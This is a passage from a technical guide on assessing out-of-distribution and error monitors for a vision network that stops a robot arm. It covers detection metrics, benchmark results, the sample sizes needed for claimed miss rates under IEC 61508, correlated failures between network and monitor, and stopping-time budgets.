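$$M(t)=\frac{\text{cases that need an alarm, with } s<t}{\text{all cases that need an alarm}},\qquad F(t)=\frac{\text{acceptable cases with } s\ge t}{\text{all acceptable cases}}$$

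A report must state whether "cases that need an alarm" means OOD inputs or hazardous errors, because the same monitor at the same threshold will usually have a different miss rate for each.

Research papers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate, $1-M(t)$, against $F(t)$ for every threshold $t$. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen case that needs an alarm scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting half. Random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

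Another common measure, FPR@95, has a misleading name. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which sounds like false alarms. But in Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues' *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), as in much of the field, the "positive" result is that an image is familiar. FPR@95 is then the share of OOD images that the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones, which is the miss rate at a false alarm rate of 5%:

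$$\text{FPR@95}=M(t)\quad\text{with } t \text{ set so that } F(t)=5\%$$

If a report treats the alarm as the positive result, the same label means the false alarm rate at 95% detection, or $F(t)$ with $t$ set so that $M(t)=5\%$. The two meanings can give very different values, as two invented monitors show. Monitor A scores 80% of the hidden workers above every acceptable image but scores the other 20% no differently from acceptable images. Monitor B scores every hidden worker above 80% of the acceptable images but no differently from the remaining 20%.

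| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 80% | 5% |
| Miss rate at 5% false alarms | 19% | 75% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 75% | 19% |

Monitor A is far better for a robot that must rarely stop unnecessarily, while Monitor B might suit an office where a clerk can easily review one file in five. The AUROC does not distinguish them, and an "FPR@95 of 19%" could describe either.

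### Risk, coverage and the cost of a rejection

For a reject option, the natural measures are coverage $\varphi$ and selective risk $R$. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives standard definitions, which for $N$ test inputs become

$$\varphi(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s(x_i)<t],\qquad R(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\text{output } i \text{ is wrong}]\;\mathbb{1}[s(x_i)<t]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s(x_i)<t]}$$

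where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against $\varphi$ as the threshold moves, so it carries the same information as the accuracy-rejection curve in AESIA's guide. With a useless score, the curve is flat, because rejecting outputs at random leaves the error rate unchanged.

Many papers reduce the curve to the area under it, the AURC. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. Among 100 outputs, an error on the most confident one adds about seven times as much to the AURC as an error on the one ranked 50th. The paper proposes the AUGRC instead, which uses the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted, and this reduces the factor to about two. On five of six data sets, the new measure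 substantially changed the ranking of the 13 scoring methods compared.

For a safety function, extra weight on confident errors is not obviously a flaw, since the crouching worker is one. But an area averages over thresholds that the product will never use. A method can win on area because it does well at 50–70% coverage and still lose at 80%, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out. Reporting several summary measures does not necessarily add evidence either. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) gives the identity

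$$\text{AUGRC}=a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

where $a$ is the network's accuracy and the AUROC measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Two monitors on the same network share the same $a$, so the AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as the AUROC.

To choose a point on the curve, the provider has to decide how bad a rejection is compared with an error. Let a wrong output cost 1, a rejection cost $c$ and a correct output cost nothing. If the most likely answer is right with probability $p_{\max}$, giving that answer has an expected cost of $1-p_{\max}$, while rejecting costs $c$. Rejecting is cheaper when $1-p_{\max}>c$, so the system should

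$$\text{reject when } p_{\max}<1-c$$

Under Chow's rule, a system rejects an input when its confidence in its prediction is below $1-c$, where $c$ is how bad a rejection is relative to an error. For example, if having a doctor review a rejected scan is one-twentieth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, then $c=0.05$ and the system should reject scans when its confidence is below 95%. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) cites Chow's 1970 work as an origin of selective classification.

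The rule treats all errors alike, which doesn't suit the robot cell, where missing a worker is much worse than stopping for an empty cell. Let $q$ be the probability that someone is in the cell, and suppose the provider judges a missed worker to be 10,000 times as bad as a stop. Moving the arm then has an expected loss of $10{,}000q$ and stopping has a loss of 1, so the arm should move only if $q$ is below 0.0001. The network's average "person" score for the crouching worker was 0.02, so the arm would have stopped under this threshold.

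However, the arm would also stop for every empty image with a score of 0.0001 or more, which could be most of them. The rule assumes that a score of 0.0001 means one chance in 10,000, and checking that takes far more images than checking a score of 0.9. An assessor should ask for calibration evidence at the scores where the decision changes.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A monitor that ranks inputs well can still raise too many false alarms to be usable when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is OOD, and the monitor detects 95% of OOD inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. In a million inputs, it would detect 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and raise 49,995 false alarms on the other 999,900, so only about one alarm in 527 would be genuine.

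At ten images a second, a million images take about 28 hours, so the false alarms would average one every two seconds. They would come in clusters, because consecutive images are alike, but the robot would still get little done. Someone would probably raise the threshold or bypass the monitor. Averaging one false alarm per eight-hour shift would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 288,000. The provider could require three suspicious images in a row before stopping the robot, but that would delay the stop by 0.2 seconds, during which an arm moving at 2 m/s travels 0.4 m.

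Neither AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common OOD inputs are, so neither can reveal this problem. An assessor can ask for the number of false alarms per hour of normal operation, which a provider can measure by running the monitor on ordinary recordings.

### What the benchmarks found

Researchers divide unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images into near OOD, which resemble the training images, and far OOD, which plainly do not. For a network that recognises dog breeds, a breed missing from its training data is near OOD and a handwritten digit is far OOD. A monitor can detect one kind well and the other badly.

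In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from four research fields that had rarely tested their methods against each other. They used six image collections, with ordinary test images, altered images and images of new classes. No published method beat the simple softmax baselines across the whole range. Methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly on far OOD images. For example, when a network trained on house numbers received photographs of animals and vehicles, a Mahalanobis monitor had a better (lower) AURC than softmax (0.049 against 0.053). On wildlife-camera images of species left out of training, the Mahalanobis monitor did much worse than softmax (0.360 against 0.267).

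Later work has mostly confirmed that no method performs best everywhere. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely detected errors better than softmax confidence, and a medical benchmark in which no score was best across all settings.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports the most controlled comparison. It covers 21 monitors on 56 versions of one network design, all trained on the same images but in different ways, against eight OOD data sets. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and monitor explained another 21%. A good published result for a monitor is therefore weak evidence that it will work on the provider's network.

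Krumpl and colleagues also found that detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the level reached by the standard training method, and then declined slightly. A provider who retrains a detector to make it more accurate should therefore test the monitor again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Near-OOD inputs remain very hard to detect. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set from ImageNet's labelling mistakes, using 655 validation images that human annotators found to belong to none of the 1,000 classes. These images are difficult by design, because people had once accepted them as familiar. Every combination of eight networks and 21 monitors missed most of them, and the best had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. Even with the addition of models that compare images with text, no combination got below 51%.

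Monitors can perform worse outside image recognition. *MOOD* (2026) tested, in 264 settings, monitors for networks that predict the properties of materials. For every monitor that learned without labels, the median AUROC was within 0.01 of 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. Monitors trained with labels were only slightly better on average.

These numbers do not directly predict how a monitor will perform in the robot cell. Most OOD benchmarks use objects from new classes, whereas the worker in steam belongs to a class the network knows and only the image is degraded. A provider who cites a benchmark result, good or bad, still has to test the monitor on images with steam.

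### Errors or unfamiliar inputs?

Researchers disagree about what a monitor should detect, and a monitor that does well under one definition can fail under another. Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three monitors separated different groups of images. "Nearest neighbours" measures the distance to the closest training images, and GRAM compares statistics from many layers of the network with those for the training images. The table gives average AUROC in percent, where 50% is no better than chance.

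| Monitor | Familiar images the network got right, against OOD | Familiar images it got wrong, against OOD | Right against wrong answers on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network gets the familiar ones right. Krumpl and colleagues consider this an advantage because the score responds only to unfamiliarity. But it also means that GRAM cannot help stop wrong answers on familiar images.

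Guérin and colleagues argued in 2022 that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch, partly because errors are more clearly defined than OOD inputs. Someone has to decide how much brightening makes an image OOD, whereas an answer to a labelled test image is either right or wrong. They also compared six monitors in 54 combinations of network and OOD data, and the rankings changed depending on whether monitors were scored on detecting errors or OOD inputs. One monitor draws boxes around the features of the training images and raises an alarm for anything outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but this advantage did not show up when monitors were scored on OOD inputs. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also uses error-based scoring, in a study of how to choose thresholds.

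The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs comes from safety engineering. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims hold only within the intended domain, so the system has to detect when it has left that domain. It also has to detect gaps in the training data, such as a traffic sign that appears in only a few images.

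An error-based test can include only images that someone collected and labelled. If none of them contains steam, a measured miss rate of 2% on errors applies to dry air and may be badly wrong during a wash-down. A familiarity check can warn that the figure no longer applies, but it doesn't estimate how many errors the monitor misses on familiar images. An assessor needs the error-based miss rate to judge the remaining risk, and the OOD results to judge where that miss rate applies.

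It is easy to confuse detecting errors with detecting unfamiliar inputs in a provider's file. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a network that inspects car welds at Renault. LNE, an independent French testing body, evaluated the monitor on 11,000 images and found that it detected 90–100% of the cases it should have, though with too many false alarms. The paper explains that a high detection rate matters because passing a bad weld is dangerous. But LNE counted an alarm as correct if the image had medium or heavy noise, whether or not the network had judged the weld correctly. If the network passed a bad weld in a clean image and the monitor raised no alarm, that would not count as a miss.

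Dario and colleagues used the same measures to compare both kinds of monitor on a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the limits of use, the second compared image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The paper reports each result as a share of all 2,212 test images, and the figures below are converted from those shares.

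| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 20.2% |
| Limits of use | 23% | 80% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 81% | 19.9% |
| Signs of error inside the network | 20% | 89% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 59% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but the system rejected 41% of the images, and the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Rejecting images at random would have left it at 20.2%, so the monitor for unfamiliar inputs was barely better than chance on these ordinary images. In heavy artificial fog, that monitor caught 96% of the errors, against 27% for the monitor inside the network, but it also rejected 95% of all the images. That may be acceptable if fog is rare and the pilot can take over.

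*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) offers one way to settle the dispute, which is to evaluate OOD detection and error prediction together, using two scores for each input. On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using two scores gave substantially more reliable classifiers than using one. For a monitor that the safety argument depends on, the miss rate on hazardous errors should still come first, because people get hurt by wrong outputs, not by unfamiliar inputs.

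### What a test report should state

No published text on monitors specifies what such a report should contain, so the following is what an assessor could reasonably ask for.

The report should state the threshold and the numerical precision of the score. Precision matters because rounding can make different scores identical. When Jaeger and colleagues ran one accurate network with ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding turned 82% of its top softmax scores into exactly 1, so the monitor could no longer rank them. The AUROC for detecting errors was 95% with 64-bit numbers, 86% with 32-bit numbers, and 69% with 16-bit numbers, which are common on small devices.

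The report should also explain how the provider set the threshold. The provider can fix an acceptable false alarm rate and find the threshold that gives it on ordinary images, or fix a maximum selective risk. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) takes the second approach for software that identifies molecules. It uses an algorithm to find a threshold that meets the target risk at a chosen level of statistical confidence, then checks the actual risk on separate data.

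The provider needs separate sets of images for building the monitor, choosing the threshold and running the final test. A random split is not enough if many of the images are nearly identical. Dario and colleagues put all images of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because pictures of the same runway are too similar. In the robot cell, the provider should split the recordings by wash-down, so that frames from one cloud of steam don't appear in both the tuning set and the test set.

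If the monitor learned from examples of unfamiliar inputs, the provider should also keep some kinds of input out of development and use them only for testing. A learned steam monitor, for example, should be tested under a condition, such as a dirty lens or low winter sun, that was not used to develop it. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines detectors fitted and tested on different images from the same OOD data set. Such a detector can score well by recognising the data set. The remedy is to fit it on some data sets and test it on a different one. The problem did not arise when developers tuned only a single constant on a designated validation set, so an assessor can worry less about a monitor with one adjustable number.

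The report should give the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the number of cases for each condition. It should also separate near and far out-of-distribution inputs, as *RankOOD* (2025) does for 34 methods. Dario and colleagues altered their runway images in 15 ways, and their monitor for unfamiliar images gave very different results across them. With medium defocus blur, it rejected every image, so it missed no errors but the system never gave an answer. With medium frosted-glass blur, it rejected 16% of the wrong answers and 22% of the right ones, which is worse than rejecting at random.

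## How much testing supports a claimed miss rate

Suppose a provider tests a monitor on 50 steamy images, each with a hidden worker, and the monitor catches all 50. The measured miss rate is zero, but a monitor that misses almost 6% of such workers would also catch all 50 about one time in twenty. The number of test cases a provider needs depends on the failure rate allowed for the safety function, so an assessor should start with that rate.

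### The numerical targets in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 assigns two sets of numbers to its safety integrity levels, both reproduced in Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026).

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
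| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

A low-demand function acts at most once a year, like a smoke alarm in a home. A high-demand function acts more often, and a continuous one keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Machinery functions are usually high-demand or continuous, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. The robot cell fits this pattern because workers walk in many times a shift.

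One column contains probabilities and the other contains rates, because the failures do harm in different ways. A broken smoke alarm is harmless until there is a fire, so engineers ask how likely it is to be broken at that moment. When people rely on a function all day, almost any dangerous failure soon puts someone at risk, so engineers ask how often it fails. For low demand, Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints an explanation by the IEC, gives

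$$h=d\times \mathrm{PFD_{avg}}$$

where $h$ is the rate of hazardous events, $d$ is the rate of demands and $\mathrm{PFD_{avg}}$ is the average probability of failure on demand.

A fire-suppression system with a failure probability of 0.005 per demand is in the SIL 2 band for low demand. With one fire every ten years, it fails to act about once in 2,000 years. A stopping function with the same failure probability but 20 demands a day fails every ten days. SIL 2 for high demand allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, or about 114 years. According to Analog Devices, the two measures give the same result only at about one demand per 10,000 hours. A provider who claims SIL 2 for the robot cell because the monitor misses fewer than 1% of hidden workers has applied the low-demand limit to a high-demand function.

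### From a target to a number of cases

TR 5469 relates the size of a test database to target failure rates and confidence intervals. It gives no formula, but one can be derived from elementary probability.

Let $p$ be the monitor's true miss rate. If the test cases are independent, the monitor catches each one with probability $1-p$ and catches all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most $p$, the provider needs enough cases that a monitor with a miss rate of exactly $p$ would get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

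$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For small $p$, the required number is roughly $3/p$. If one miss occurs, the provider has to add the probability of exactly one miss, $np(1-p)^{n-1}$, to the left-hand side, which raises the required number by more than half.

| Claimed miss rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
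| At most 1% | 299 | 473 |
| At most 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The 95% confidence level means that a monitor with a miss rate above 1% would pass the 299-case test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular monitor has a miss rate of 1% or less.

The provider also has to fix the test plan in advance. If it runs batches of 299 until one contains no misses, a monitor with a true miss rate of 1% has a 40% chance of passing within ten batches. A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, passes a single batch only 22% of the time, so a provider that expects a few misses should plan a larger test that allows for them.

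In the earlier test with a mannequin, the network output "empty" and the monitor raised no alarm in 8 of 200 steamy images, or 4%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. If one worker a day walks into the steam, a 4% failure rate means a missed stop every 25 days on average, or $1.7\times10^{-3}$ per hour, which is more than 150 times the upper limit for SIL 1. To meet that limit, the system could fail on at most 0.024% of entries, and demonstrating this would take about 12,500 independent entries without a failure. At one entry a day, that would take 34 years, so locking the cell door while the hoses are running would be much easier.

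### Are the cases independent and representative?

A 30-second clip at ten frames a second contains 300 frames, which is enough for the 299-case test on paper. But every frame shows the same worker behind the same cloud, so the monitor will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. Survey statisticians handle such clusters with an effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

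where $m$ is the number of cases in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With one clip of 300 frames and $\rho=0.9$, the effective sample size is 1.1. For 299 independent cases, the provider needs something closer to 299 separate wash-downs, with workers in different places and different clothes.

The test cases must also be a representative sample of those that occur in use. A set of OOD images that a tester chose doesn't meet this condition, however large it is. If the monitor catches all 299 workers in such a set, the result supports a miss rate of at most 1% only on images like the ones the tester chose. The miss rate in the factory may be much higher or lower.

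Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this problem defeats almost all image test sets. They use a formula for the mean squared error of a measured accuracy:

$$\text{MSE}=E[\rho_s^2]\times\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\times\sigma^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images that could occur, $n$ is the number tested, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's accuracy across images, and $\rho_s$ is the correlation between an image's inclusion in the test and the model's accuracy on it. With random selection, $E[\rho_s^2]$ is $1/(N-1)$ and the error shrinks as $n$ grows. If nobody knows how the selection relates to difficulty, the best general bound is about $\sigma^2$ regardless of test size, so testing another million images may not help. In one of the paper's examples, a correlation of 0.1 makes a test on half of all possible images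 no more informative than a random sample of 100.

This is a worst-case argument and is strongest for open-ended tasks such as recognising household objects. Goldman and Tsotsos allow an exception that fits the robot cell quite well. If a hospital collects every X-ray it takes in a year, and its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. Similarly, a provider could record every entry into the cell for several months. The result would apply to that cell as long as its cleaning routine stays the same. A provider who sells to 40 factories would have to sample the factories too.

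Goldman and Tsotsos also reject OOD detectors as a solution, because developers evaluate the detectors on test sets with the same weakness. They recommend judging how a model reaches its decisions instead. This can expose a bad monitor, such as one that responds to night lighting instead of steam, but it doesn't produce a miss rate. TR 5469 also cautions that an explanation taken from a network's middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate it.

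### Testing by condition

If an event is rare but severe, TR 5469 considers it appropriate to include it in the test data more often than it occurs, in proportion to its risk. This makes sense, since a random sample of 1,000 entries might contain only a handful in steam. But the overall miss rate on such a test no longer describes normal use. The provider has to estimate a rate for each condition and then weight it by how often the condition occurs:

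$$\hat p=\sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h$$

Suppose half the test cases are in steam, although steam accounts for only 5% of entries in use. The monitor misses 4% of cases in steam and 0.2% in dry air. The pooled miss rate is 2.1%, but the rate weighted by conditions in use is 0.39%. The assessor also needs the 4% figure, because the lower miss rate in dry air doesn't protect a worker in steam.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, found a large difference of this kind when they ran an object detector on 10,000 street images. They treated each labelled person as a test case.

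| Condition | People in the images | Detected | Share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain at night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 23% |

The overall figure matches the one for clear days and does not show the result in fog. With only 22 people, the true detection rate in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, but even 45% is well below 65%. A small group of cases can therefore reveal a serious weakness, although it cannot demonstrate a low miss rate. The uncertainty may be larger because people in the same image share the same fog and are not independent cases.

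CUBICS combines the counts with a prior assumption, which strongly affects the estimate when there is little data. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS started from an assumed detection rate of 50%, so it estimated 33%, with high uncertainty. That is better than reporting 0% from one case, but an assessor should ask for the counts behind an estimate like this. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, even small amounts raised the fog estimate. A slow humidity sensor could cause the same mistake in the robot cell by labelling the first seconds of a wash-down as dry.

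Testing by condition also requires more cases, at least 1,495 to show a miss rate of at most 1% separately in each of five conditions. It doesn't help with conditions that nobody listed, and, as Goldman and Tsotsos point out, weighting cannot remove a selection bias within a condition. Such a bias is likely in steam. The people who label the images may not see a worker behind the densest clouds and so label those images "empty", which removes the hardest cases from the test. Using a mannequin in a known position, or a second sensor that sees through steam, would avoid this.

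### When the network and the monitor fail together

A provider may report that the network is wrong on 2.1% of inputs and that the monitor misses 5.9% of errors, then multiply the two to get an undetected error rate of 0.12%. This is valid only if the monitor works equally well on inputs where the network is often wrong, or if the 5.9% was measured on the network's own errors.

Let $f(x)$ be the chance that the network errs on input $x$, and $g(x)$ the chance that the monitor would miss that error. The chance of an undetected error on $x$ is $f(x)g(x)$, and its average over the inputs in use is

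$$E[fg]=E[f]\,E[g]+\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)$$

The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for the network also tend to be hard for the monitor. For example, 10% of a system's inputs might be hard for both.

| Inputs | Share | Network errs, $f$ | Monitor would miss the error, $g$ | Undetected errors, $fg$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Hard | 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
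| Average | | 0.0209 | 0.059 | 0.0100 |

The joint rate is about 1.0%, eight times the 0.12% expected if the network's errors and the monitor's misses were independent. About 96% of the network's errors are on the hard inputs, where the monitor misses half of them, so its miss rate on the network's own errors is 48%. A provider would measure 5.9% only by planting artificial errors evenly across all the inputs. When a file contains a miss rate, an assessor should therefore ask whether it was measured on the network's own errors or on planted ones.

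The covariance can also be negative. In a cell where steam causes most of the errors, for example, a humidity limit might miss half of the errors on easy inputs but only 1% on hard ones. Its average miss rate would be high, at 45%, but the joint rate would be only 0.065%, about 15 times lower than with the first monitor. A provider who chose between the two by average miss rate would pick the worse one.

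This analysis comes from research on software diversity, in which several teams write separate programs for the same task, hoping the programs will fail on different inputs. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than independence predicts. In 1986 Knight and Leveson found this effect in an experiment with 27 versions of one program. In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods, and showed that the covariance between their programs' failures can then be negative. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies a similar covariance term to redundant perception networks.

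Recent work on AI agents has produced figures of a similar size. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses a measured correlation between the errors of two steps in a language-model agent. If each step fails 5% of the time, both would fail in 0.25% of cases with independent errors, but with the measured correlation both fail in 1.67%, or 6.7 times as often. The same correlation helps in a process that fails when either step fails, because it lowers the probability of failure from 9.75% to 8.33%. It is harmful for a network and its monitor, because they fail dangerously only when both fail.

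The method of measuring this effect in language-model agents carries over to cameras, although the size of the effect does not. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes such a method for AI systems that write and check software. The tester compares how often the checker misses independently planted flaws with how often it misses the builder's own flaws, to see how far the builder's and checker's failures coincide. The paper recommends a separate result with confidence intervals for each class of fault, because a checker can be independent of the builder on one class and closely correlated with it on another. For the robot cell, the classes might be steam, low contrast and partly hidden workers.

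Littlewood also worked with Rushby on a way to avoid estimating the covariance, using pairs in which one component is simple enough that it may contain no faults. Engineers can then multiply the complex component's failure probability by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), a neural network is unlikely to achieve this "possible perfection", given how many attacks can fool one. A few lines of code that enforce a humidity limit are more likely to achieve it. But even code with no faults won't stop the arm when it should if the humidity limit is the wrong requirement, since steam can hide a worker before it reaches the humidity sensor.

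### Do SIL figures fit a learned component?

Many safety engineers object to any comparison between a test on images and the SIL bands. In conventional practice, they calculate failure rates only for random hardware failures, and they control software faults through the quality of the development process. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) keeps this division. A neural network's misses are systematic, so it has no failure rate in the sense that a relay does.

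The usual reply is that the randomness is in the images. Nobody knows which scene the camera will see next, so the network fails at unpredictable times even though its response to each scene is fixed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies this idea to a learned sign detector in an emergency braking system. It defines the probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses to random images, and its fault tree treats those responses as if they were random failures with a constant probability.

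The reply works for single images that arrive as they did in the test, but it is weaker for sequences. Suppose the network misses a worker in 10% of images, and the arm stops if the network detects a person in any of five consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the network misses the worker in all five images once in 100,000 sequences. If every miss comes from a cloud that hides the worker for all five images, this happens once in ten sequences. The paper acknowledges this as the worst case, in which the detector fails consistently.

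A SIL claim based on an image test is therefore hard to defend, because the level also requires rigorous development that no test can replace. Leaving the misses out of the risk calculation would be worse. The relay and brakes in the robot cell might fail dangerously once in ten million hours. The missed stops in steam, at $1.7\times10^{-3}$ per hour, would be more than 10,000 times as frequent, so a file with only the hardware figure would omit nearly all of the risk.

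Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, makes the more basic objection that TR 5469 does not adequately address systems such as adaptive flight control. TR 5469 describes an AI system as a model, which contains the knowledge, and an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. In this description, the algorithm has no safety role of its own, so existing standards can often cover it. In the adaptive flight control that NASA tested on a modified F-15, a neural network helps to generate the commands that move the aircraft's control surfaces. The controller contains the AI, embodies the goals of the application and directly affects safety, so it fits TR 5469's description of neither the model nor the algorithm.

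For a network that stops learning before use, one could reasonably argue that Ladkin puts the dividing line in the wrong place. If the trained weights are the model and the code that multiplies them is the algorithm, a flight controller fits TR 5469's description, since prediction is only an example of an output. This argument doesn't cover the NASA controller, which kept adapting in flight. Ladkin also complains that TR 5469 defines neither "model" nor "algorithm". The published text does define "AI model", but it doesn't define "algorithm".

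Ladkin's proposed alternative is more useful for the robot cell than the criticism. Ladkin calls a domain precise if its questions have definite answers in the real world, and vague otherwise. A model is accurate if its answers agree with the real ones, and traceable if it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. "Is there a person in the cell?" is precise, but "Is this image unfamiliar?" is vague, which supports Guérin and colleagues' case for scoring monitors on errors. Ladkin calls the statistical evaluation of safety-related software "controversial" and leaves open how to turn these properties into an estimate of risk. But showing that a vision model is accurate on the questions it will face still requires test cases, and the assessor has to ask how many there were and where they came from.

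The next edition of IEC 61508 may not settle how much testing a claimed miss rate needs. Its final vote closed on 13 November 2026, according to the entry for part 7 by IEC (2026). A draft that BSI published for comment covers Class II AI technology only in combination with the additional requirements in TS 22440, which is unfinished. Alexeev (2025), who works on functional safety at the consultancy Gofore, considers it still "quite open" how much statistical testing such algorithms need.

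### What to ask for instead of one number

An assessor can ask for a table of results by condition, where a failure means a person was in the cell and the arm did not stop. This measures the network and the monitor together, so the assessor doesn't have to assume that they fail independently. Each case should be a separate entry into the cell, not a frame. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Share of entries in use | Entries tested | Failures | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Share × limit |
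|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air | 94% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Steam by day | 4.5% | 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Dirty lens | 1% | 60 | 1 | 7.7% | 0.08% |
| Steam at night | 0.5% | 0 | – | 100% | 0.50% |

A provider could truthfully summarise this test as one failure in 3,360 entries, or 0.03%. The last column adds up to a rough, conservative total of 0.7%, most of it from a condition the provider never tested. That condition is given a limit of 100%, which is harsh, because no data supports a lower one.

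The assessor should also ask how the provider chose the entries, how many came from the same wash-down, where the shares in the second column come from, and whether anyone fixed the number of cases before the test. The answers apply only to the version tested. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) limits its reliability certificates for AI agents to one pattern of use and one set of model versions, and warns against carrying a certificate over to an upgraded model. Even retraining on the same images can produce a network that behaves differently if the order of the training data changes, as Ladkin (2022) noted in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, when TR 5469 was still a draft.

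If the total is too high, the table shows where to reduce it. Testing another 3,000 dry entries would lower it by less than 0.05 percentage points, while testing 300 entries in steam at night without a failure would lower it by almost 0.5 points. A rule that keeps the arm switched off during night wash-downs would also lower it by almost 0.5 points, without requiring any images.

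## Checking what happens after an alarm, and the records kept in use

Even a monitor that detects every cloud of steam may not protect the worker if the arm stops too late. Article 15(4) of the AI Act lets providers use fail-safe plans but sets no response time, so the provider has to derive one from the hazard. An assessor can then check the calculation and ask for measurements.

### Is there enough time to stop?

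After an error, the monitor has to detect the problem, the controller has to decide on a response, a switch has to transfer control to the fallback, and the fallback has to bring the equipment to a safe state. Together, these delays must be shorter than the time from the error to the harm:

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{switch}}+t_{\text{fallback}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and the monitor waits for three suspicious images in a row before raising an alarm, to limit false alarms. A worker walks in at 1.6 m/s with the front of a cloud of steam, and the network outputs "empty". The arm is 2.34 m away and moving towards the worker at 2 m/s, so the gap closes at 3.6 m/s, which leaves 0.65 seconds before they meet.

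| Step | Arm at 2 m/s | Arm at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: up to 0.1 s until the next image, 0.2 s for two more, 0.05 s of processing | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |
| Decision by the controller | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
| Switch: the relay cuts the power | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
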